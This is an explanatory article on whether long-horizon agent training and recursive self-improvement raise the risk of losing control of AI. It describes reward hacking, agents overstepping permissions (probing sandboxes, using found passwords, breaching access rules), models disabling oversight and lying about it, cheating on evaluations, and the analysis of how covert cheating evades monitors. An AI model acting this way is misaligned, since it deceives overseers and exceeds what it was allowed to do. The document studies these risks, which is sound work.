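# Long-horizon training, recursive self-improvement and the risk of losing control of AI

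## Background: AI agents, their training and loss of control

Long-horizon training teaches AI models to work on one problem for hours or days, finding their own methods and continuing after failures. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Both may weaken human control over AI. A model that works alone for a day makes many choices before anyone checks them, and a laboratory where AI does most of the research may have few people who can follow each step. The two questions are whether training models to persist on long, open-ended tasks makes losing control of them more likely, and whether AI that builds AI could improve faster than humans can oversee it.

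Both questions became urgent in 2026, when AI companies began to report on them from their own work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave some of its staff a model that could work unattended for very long periods, saw behaviour that its existing tests had not caught, and paused access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, says that persistence, a model's tendency to keep trying after failures instead of stopping or asking, gives long-running models "more opportunities to take unwanted actions". In June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had announced that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents taking on more of its researchers'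 work while people still set the priorities, and acknowledged that the company does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. By then OpenAI had also paused some of its training after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Both companies have an interest in making their systems sound powerful, which is a reason to treat their research claims with more caution than their admissions of failure.

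### Agents and how training shapes them

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an instruction to use one of them, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then picks another step, and the loop continues until it stops or runs out of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding software "scaffolding". Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers have an effect only if somebody acts on them, an agent can carry out a bad decision itself, for example by deleting a file.

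An agent's trajectory is everything it does and reasons in one attempt at a task. It includes the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Developers read the chain of thought, or have other models read it, for signs of trouble. This monitoring is imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when developers penalise bad behaviour in training, models can learn to evade the monitoring instead of behaving better.

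Models get their general knowledge from pre-training, in which developers adjust a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) over billions or trillions of examples. More and more of the recent gains in ability have come from later stages of training and from extra computing at the time of use. One of those later stages is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person's preference or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Put formally, training searches for weights θ that maximise the expected score

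$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

where τ is a trajectory, π_θ is the way the model chooses its steps under those weights, and R(τ) is the score that the trajectory earns. In the plainest version of the method, R depends only on how the attempt ended. Every step in a successful trajectory then gets the same push, whether it helped, did nothing or broke a rule.

Suppose a model tries eight times to repair a faulty program, and two of the attempts pass the tests. The model fixed the bug in one and rewrote the tests in the other. Both attempts score 1, so training makes the model more likely to repeat either approach.

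The rewritten tests are a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats and caught fire, it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. The training had worked properly, but the score did not measure how quickly the agent finished the race.

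Better scoring rules help, but only up to a mathematical limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a paper from 2022, calls a stand-in reward "unhackable" if no change in behaviour that raises it can lower the true reward. Across the full range of policies (rules for choosing actions, including rules that involve chance), a stand-in that doesn't rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Useful unhackable pairs do exist if the agent can choose only among a finite set of policies. The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't establish how often real training finds the hack.

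### What counts as losing control

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it when it acts badly. People can lose that ability briefly or permanently, and over one program or many systems. Using "loss of control" for all of these cases causes much confusion.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and placed 12 scenarios from it along two axes: how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, with economic impact as a rough proxy. (They call the second axis "persistence", which is unrelated to a model's persistence at a task.) They distinguish three grades. The mildest is "deviation", where an agent takes an out-of-bounds action, meaning one outside its task or its permissions, but the damage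 is small and easy to undo. For example, a coding agent with permission to work in one folder finds a password and uses it to read another team's server. After an hour its operator notices, ends the session and changes the password. In "bounded" loss of control, the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is human extinction. They based the line between deviation and bounded loss of control on the threshold at which the US government treats an event as a national-level risk, and they present none of the boundaries as exact.

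That scheme barely accounts for a future in which people are alive, perhaps even comfortable, but permanently unable to correct the AI systems around them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) does account for it. It separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and notes that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since some would instead leave humanity marginalised indefinitely.

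Published definitions draw the line at different points in this range, as two from February 2026 show. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside of anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes.

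The two definitions differ in whose control counts. The Safety Report's definition requires that nobody be in control, while the think tank's covers only the operator's control. An agent that had locked out the company running it, but that a cloud provider could still easily shut down, would meet only the think tank's definition. The definitions also differ in what must be irreversible. In the Safety Report it is the loss of control over the system, and in the think tank's definition it is the outcome. Suppose an agent wipes a database that has no backup, and its operator then switches it off without trouble. The operator never lost control of the agent, but nobody can restore the data. Read literally, the think tank's definition might cover this case. That is probably not the intent, because the think tank's own scale of warning levels, from 0 to 5, puts isolated incidents in deployed products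 at level 2 and reserves level 5 for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms with harm at scale.

Some definitions of loss of control are broader. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' summary, the definition in a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 includes a system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. On one literal reading, this includes a chatbot that answers in English when asked for French. Because definitions differ this much, people may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether loss of control has already happened or there is no evidence of it.

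A usable middle position is to define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intent and people cannot readily stop or correct them. By this definition, the agent with the stolen password is at most a warning sign, because its operator stopped it as soon as she looked. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study that measures power-seeking in AI models, similarly distinguishes single unsanctioned acts in controlled settings from loss of control.

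People can also lose control without any system resisting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them in practice. In the active form, AI systems themselves undermine oversight. The Safety Report focuses its discussion of loss of control on the active form, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in one definition. The active form is the main concern for long-running agents, but the passive form matters at least as much for AI that does AI research, because a company could lose control by delegating too much even if every system followed its instructions.

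### Misuse and malfunction

If a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank and it does, the agent is under control, but the wrong person controls it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that such misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended. Misuse could also lead to loss of control if someone deliberately built or instructed a system to escape all human control, including their own.

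Malfunction is harder to separate from loss of control, because the term usually covers any failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended, including both an invented citation in a legal brief and an agent that hides its actions from its operator. Ordinary malfunctions differ from loss of control in that people can fix them by noticing the problem, restarting the system and patching it.

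Misalignment, a system's propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, may not be the only cause of loss of control. Stix and colleagues argue that "pure malfunctions", with no misaligned goal behind them, could also cause it once a system has enough access and resources, and that such malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved alignment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, hold that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable. The two claims are compatible only if "perfectly aligned" also means free of accidents, which is a demanding standard for software. Uuk and colleagues add that sufficient safety measures might still keep a system that is not aligned under control, so evidence of misalignment is not enough to show that control has been lost.

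### Capability, propensity and opportunity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions that would all have to be present for a severe loss of control. The first is capability, which is the system's ability to undermine control, for instance by deceiving its monitors or carrying out a long plan. The second is propensity, which is what the system tends to do with its abilities, how often and why. The third is an enabling environment, or opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what the agent can reach and has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud servers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both.

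Experiments rarely test all three at once. In one experiment described in the Safety Report, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it afterwards. This is good evidence of capability but weak evidence of propensity, because the instruction pushed the models towards this behaviour and the researchers had built the opportunity for it. An incident during real work, with no such prompting, is better evidence of propensity, but such incidents are few and nobody controls the conditions.

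Uuk and colleagues tried to grade this evidence systematically. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, reward hacking, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would carry over to real deployment. They graded the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", which they say describes its strength and direction and is not a probability. Six of the eight properties got the same grade. Autonomous replication was graded "speculative" because its two studies pointed in opposite directions, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was graded "weakly implausible". No study scored high on carrying over to real deployment, and Uuk and colleagues suggest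 that responsible researchers may never be able to run a test of the most dangerous properties that would score high.

Their evidence also covers only systems available by mid-2025, and capability findings become outdated quickly. In February 2026 the Safety Report described long autonomous operation as "not yet feasible", because agents lost track of their progress and failed on longer tasks. By July OpenAI was writing about models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or weeks.

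## What persistence and open-ended problem solving are, and how models are trained for them

Discussions of long-horizon AI often conflate five properties: how long the task would take a person, how long the agent's session lasts, how persistent the model is after failures, how open-ended the problem is, and how far ahead the model's goals reach, if it has any. For example, how long an agent runs doesn't necessarily reflect how difficult its work is, since it may finish a difficult task in minutes.

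Task length measures a task's difficulty by the working time a skilled person would need to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete.

Session length is how long the agent runs. An agent that looks up a shop's prices every ten minutes for a month and copies them into a spreadsheet has a month-long session, but no step would take a person more than a minute. METR similarly treats 1,000 one-hour math problems solved in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

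Persistence can be high even on a very short task. Suppose a firewall blocks an agent from uploading a file, which should take a minute. One agent reports the problem and stops, while another tries different routes and is still trying an hour later. OpenAI saw this difference in its own models. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox (a closed-off environment meant to contain an agent's actions), whereas its long-running model often kept trying. Persistence is different from skill, since a weak model can repeat the same failing command for hours.

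A problem is open-ended if the agent has to work out the method for itself, and sometimes the goal too. Converting 10,000 files by a written rule is a long task but hardly open-ended. Deciding which of two research ideas deserves a year of work is very open-ended, though it might take an expert only an afternoon. Proving a mathematical conjecture is a mixed case, because nobody knows the method but the goal is exact and a computer can check a fully formal proof.

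The time span of a model's goals depends on which future outcomes influence its choices. An agent could spend a week on a program and be influenced only by whether the tests pass at the end. A model that answers one question in ten seconds could, in principle, slant the answer to affect how its developer trains it next. Measurements of task length can't show whether training on long tasks produces goals that extend beyond the task.

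### Measuring task length

Most of the numbers quoted about long-horizon AI are METR's time horizons, which measure only task length. METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it relies mainly on expert estimates.

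METR then runs each agent six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs that scored well through reward hacking. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For example, for an agent with h = 2 hours and β = 0.7, the formula predicts success on about 80% of half-hour tasks and about 20% of eight-hour tasks, so the agent's 80% time horizon is about half an hour.

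A model's 50% horizon describes its average success on tasks of that length, but its success rate can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are unfamiliar with the project, so a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and perhaps much less for someone who knows the project.

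METR's estimates rose from about 4 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in under two years. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

The doubling time depends on the period measured. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but its estimate for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days.

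Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which means it grows about tenfold a year. Forecasters close to the data had expected less. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered those forecasts much too conservative.

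### Why the measure is near its ceiling

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. The set it used until November had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the best models passed most of them. The fitted curve therefore crosses 50% at or beyond the edge of the data, where small choices in the analysis change the estimate a lot. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the estimate of 12 hours. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

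Cheating makes this worse. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimated horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

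The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that remains untested.

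Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily after that, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore required little improvement in the models. This can't explain the later rise from half an hour to 12 hours, because longer tasks in that range are harder for AI.

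The November update raised the ceiling by adding much longer tasks. But the human times for those tasks are estimates, and METR had already estimated, rather than measured, the times for most of its long tasks. The update also added more open-ended work, on which models did poorly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

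Ramez Naam (2026), a sceptic about fast AI timelines, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts mislead even about ordinary research work. He compared METR-style horizons, extrapolated from a general index of AI benchmarks, with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported from internal use. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, and METR has itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Still, the gap is large enough that a work-week horizon does not establish that a model can replace an employee for a week.

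Time horizons also reveal little about rare failures, which matter most for safety. METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, to measure the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, but it has fewer tasks than that in total.

### Why long tasks demand error recovery

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right with a probability of 99%, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent succeeds with probability

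$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The agent's chance of success is about one half at 69 steps and about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000 steps. To have a one-half chance at 1,000 steps without correcting any mistakes, it could make only about one mistake per 1,400 steps.

Repairing mistakes helps just as much as avoiding them. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected mistake. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%, and doesn't fall to 37% until the task reaches 1,000 steps. So a model can become able to do tasks ten times as long without getting any better at the individual steps. To do this, it has to check its work, recognise dead ends and keep trying other approaches after a failure.

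The calculation treats mistakes as independent, but often they aren't. If each run of a two-hour task had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's runs all succeeded or all failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Much of its failure came from tasks it couldn't do, where more attempts of the same kind would not have helped.

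### How developers train for long tasks

The leading companies publish little about how they train their strongest models. The fullest descriptions come from developers that release their models' weights. In its 2025 report on the R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average:

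$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

R_i is the score of attempt i. A_i is the attempt's "advantage", which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages everything the model did in that attempt. In the earlier example of the faulty program, two of eight attempts pass the tests, so the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two passing attempts each get an advantage of about +1.7, and the six failing ones each get about −0.6.

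Rewards for final outcomes can produce persistence even if no developer sets out to train it. An attempt scores 0 if the model gives up or ends by asking the user a question, unless the developers have built in a simulated user who answers. An attempt that continues through five failures and then passes scores 1, so training makes the model more likely to keep going. If the grader doesn't check how the model reached the result, that includes continuing past a restriction.

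Long tasks also require models to reason at length. DeepSeek rewarded an early version of R1 only for correct answers in the required format. During training, its answers still grew much longer, and it checked its work and changed its approach more often. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Developers now give models large reasoning budgets, which limit how much text a model may write while working, so that this behaviour can develop.

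The method weakens as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail more than 99% of the time. Every score then equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers can avoid this by starting with tasks that the model sometimes completes and lengthening them as it improves. Each attempt also takes more time and computing power, and an agent may work for a whole day to produce a single pass or fail.

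Assigning credit is also difficult, because an outcome reward applies equally to every step. Of 3,000 steps in a successful attempt, perhaps five were decisive and 200 were mistakes that the agent later repaired. Over enough attempts, the useless steps average out because they occur in failures too, but longer tasks require more attempts. Discounting, an older technique, makes the problem worse on long tasks by shrinking a reward by a fixed fraction for each step of delay. At 1% a step, a reward 1,000 steps away shrinks to about 1/23,000 of its value, so early decisions get practically no credit.

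One remedy is to train a second model to estimate, at each point, the chance that the attempt will succeed. Each step then gets credit for how much it changes the estimate. A step that finds the cause of a bug and raises the estimate from 30% to 60% gets +0.3, and one that deletes the only copy of the data might get −0.5. This method depends on accurate estimates, and half-finished projects are hard to judge, even for people. Developers can also score intermediate steps directly, which gives more feedback per attempt, but a model can learn to produce steps that only look good to the grader.

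Memory is another constraint. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session overflows it. Usually the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, to do this across many context windows, and that it had seen the model work on a task for more than 24 hours. A summary can keep the goal but leave out a condition attached to it, such as an instruction not to touch a certain database. OpenAI later found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. When it trained its long-running model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer.

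An agent can also delegate to sub-agents, each working on one part of the problem in its own context window. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model (January 2026) to direct up to 100 sub-agents. It kept the sub-agents' weights fixed during this training because of the credit problem, as it would otherwise have been hard to tell whether a failure came from bad delegation or bad execution.

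All these methods depend on a score, which is easiest to get when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. Current training therefore improves models' ability to find methods much more than their ability to choose goals.

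### Two mathematical results

Persistence has achieved the most in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n: for any ε above zero, it is at most n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs. It was the same long-running model to which OpenAI paused its staff's access. The result doesn't separate the effect of persistence from that of greater mathematical ability. To do that, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same problem with a much shorter limit on how long it could work.

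The second result came from many agents working at once. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to a September 2026 article in Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that was about 100 years of agent time. No agent had to work longer than 88 hours, because the system could try an enormous number of approaches that failed.

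How open-ended the agents' work was depends on who came up with the method, which is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the central idea and the agents carried it out. If OpenAI is right, the agents also found the approach. In either case, people chose the problem and stated exactly what would count as a solution.

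## The argument from capability, opportunity and reward

A model that keeps working on a proof after many failed attempts has skills that would also help it get past a firewall. The argument that training these skills makes loss of control more likely has four premises:

1. The skills that finish long tasks, such as planning, recovering from errors and finding ways round obstacles, are the ones an agent would need to act without permission.
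2. Longer sessions give an agent more chances to take an unwanted action.
3. Rewards for outcomes reinforce out-of-bounds methods when permitted ones fail.
4. People check long work less closely, and steps that look harmless alone can add up to something nobody would approve.

If all four hold, long-horizon training makes out-of-bounds actions more common and harder to catch. Loss of control also requires that people can't readily stop or correct the system. The argument doesn't depend on models seeking power or their own survival. For example, an agent trained only to pass today's test could break into a server to pass it.

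### Skills that finish long tasks

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its payroll software, but the tests fail because the agent can't reach a licence server. The agent reads the error message, looks for another route through the network, finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file and logs in with it. An engineer with permission to use that password might take the same steps. Since only the permission differs, developers can't easily train the useful skill without the harmful one.

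Training on longer work seems to build such skills. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained with four horizons. Across 36 tasks, agents trained with the longest horizon hit an error, repaired it and succeeded 42 times, compared with 27 times for agents trained with a horizon a quarter as long. They also avoided more errors, and on five of the tasks their pass rate was 80% instead of 50%. These were ordinary technical errors that any employer would want fixed.

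The main reply to the first premise is that every useful worker has these skills. A locksmith could burgle houses and a system administrator could wipe the company's servers, but few do, because being able to do harm does not make someone inclined to do it. Models differ enormously in their propensity to break rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that lacked a required signature. With the same tools and the same instructions to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke rules written in internal documents in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b did so in 89.7%. A single model's propensity can also change with its surroundings. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut one kind of out-of-bounds behaviour more than 100-fold.

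The comparison with human workers has limits, because a company may run thousands of copies of a model that all share the same flaw, whereas a dishonest locksmith is one person. Good behaviour today also may not last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. The first premise is true, but it only establishes what agents could do.

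### More hours, more chances

Let q be the chance that an agent takes an unwanted action in any given hour. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one such action in n hours is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

At a 0.1% chance per hour, the risk is about 9.5% over 100 hours and about 63% over 1,000.

But a hundred separate one-hour tasks also carry a 9.5% risk, so a company that needs 100 hours of work from its agents faces the same risk however it divides the hours. Session length itself matters only if the hourly risk rises as a session goes on, or if the work is checked less often in longer sessions.

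Even a slow rise in the rate would matter a lot. If the rate starts at 0.1% and climbs by 0.01 percentage points every hour, it reaches only about 1.1% in the hundredth hour, but the risk over the whole 100-hour session is about 45%.

The hourly rate could plausibly rise during a long task. An agent that is still working after 80 hours has probably used up the obvious permitted methods, and its summaries may have lost some of its instructions. It may also have gained new access. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted by Ramesh (2026) in *When the sandbox won't hold*, says that a long-running task can create new risk as it proceeds, so each new capability should prompt a reassessment of whether to continue. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they could work, but a constant hourly rate would produce the same result.

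The timing of violations within a run is better evidence, and it shows no clear rise. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents act on behalf of simulated patients, for example by scheduling care and releasing medical records. Among runs that achieved all their required outcomes but breached a permission, the first breach came a median of 42% of the way through, and 35% of first breaches came in the first third. If breaches were rare and their rate constant, those figures would be about 50% and 33%. A steeply rising rate would put most first breaches in the second half. Runs that broke a rule were longer than valid ones (80 steps against 56), but harder tasks could cause both the extra steps and the breaches. The runs are also too short to rule out a rise over several days.

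These results also cast doubt on the formula's assumption that hours are independent. In seven of the simulated worlds, agents achieved every required outcome in 52 runs, but none of those runs passed the strict check, because each world contained one permission that almost all agents missed. The risk in these worlds depended on whether the agent met a particular situation, and hardly at all on the number of hours. A long, open-ended task may be riskier than a hundred repeats of a routine one-hour task mainly because it leads an agent into situations that its developers never tested.

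Unwanted actions go unnoticed for longer when people check an agent's work less often. If a person reviews the work every hour and spots whatever went wrong, an unwanted action goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. If the only review comes after 100 hours, the average delay is 50 hours, and by then the agent may have built days of further work on the result.

### What outcome rewards reinforce

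Suppose that an agent in training gets a task that it can't complete by permitted means. Stopping earns 0. A forbidden shortcut succeeds 2% of the time and then earns 1. A monitor detects the shortcut 10% of the time, which costs the agent 0.1. On average, the shortcut earns

$$0.02 \times 1 - 0.10 \times 0.1 = +0.01$$

The shortcut earns a higher average score than stopping, so training that follows the average score reinforces it, even though the monitor catches the shortcut five times as often as it works. If the developer gives a reward of 0.05 for correctly reporting that the task is broken, reporting earns more than the shortcut, and training favours reporting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announces graders that apply a similar approach in practice by rewarding models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

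The reward for reporting that a task is impossible must depend on the report being correct. Otherwise, a model with a 3% chance of solving a hard task honestly would get more reward on average by declaring it impossible.

Whether training reinforces the shortcut also depends on the algorithm. DeepSeek's formula, described earlier, divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If seven attempts stop and one takes the shortcut, getting caught discourages the shortcut exactly as strongly as succeeding encourages it, even though the penalty is only a tenth of the reward. Since the shortcut gets caught more often than it succeeds, this formula would discourage it overall, whereas training without the division would reinforce it.

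A larger penalty can make visible cheating unprofitable but leave hidden cheating profitable. If the penalty is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the shortcut is worth −0.03. But if the agent can hide the shortcut so that the monitor catches it only 2% of the time, the hidden version is worth 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.5 = +0.01.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches the same conclusion with a fuller mathematical model. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly or report that the task is unsolvable, and it loses its reward if the monitor detects cheating. This penalty restores honest work when the agent is confident that it can solve the task. On unsolvable tasks, the agent switches from open to covert cheating unless the monitor catches nearly all covert cheating. If cheating and hiding it each reduce the agent's payoff by 2% of the reward, the monitor would have to catch more than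 96% of covert cheating to prevent this.

Impossible tasks are the worst case because an honest attempt is always worth 0, so any shortcut with a positive average score is a better choice. By contrast, when permitted methods succeed 60% of the time, an honest attempt is worth about 0.6, far more than a shortcut worth 0.01. On an impossible task, a persistent agent also never reaches the success that would end its search, so it has plenty of time to find something forbidden. Merely suspecting that a task is impossible can be enough to favor cheating. In one of Hochberg's examples, covert cheating becomes the better choice once the agent thinks there is more than an 8% chance that the task is unsolvable.

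Developers often can't remove such tasks from training because they don't know which ones are broken. OpenAI says that, at the scale of its training runs, misconfigurations and unstable infrastructure make it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved in the intended way.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows that the mechanism can work in practice. Shen trained a small language model on tasks that it could complete within stated rules but that gave more reward if it broke them. In one task, the model could get more work done by calling an external service beyond its authorised allowance. Training on the task reward alone made the model do more real work, but also break the rules for extra reward much more often. In one version, only a quarter of the training tasks offered extra reward for a violation, but after 128 training updates the model committed such a violation in 97.9%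 of its attempts at the service task. The trained model also broke rules on tasks where the original model had not. Subtracting a fixed penalty for every violation partly reversed the effect, but Shen's software could detect every violation, which real monitors can't. Shen also designed the tasks to reward rule-breaking, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The best evidence for large models comes from OpenAI, which found that out-of-bounds probing had earned rewards in training and become more frequent.

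Proponents think the damage goes beyond individual shortcuts. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when violations increase reward on average, training favours treating safety rules as obstacles to get round instead of as evidence of what people want. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because a model that can recognise such training can learn to obey only during it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) similarly argues that a model that obeys only when violations would be noticed scores as well in those cases as a model that always obeys, and can collect extra reward by breaking the rules in other cases. The paper acknowledges that training may favour simple rules, which would push the other way because always obeying is simpler.

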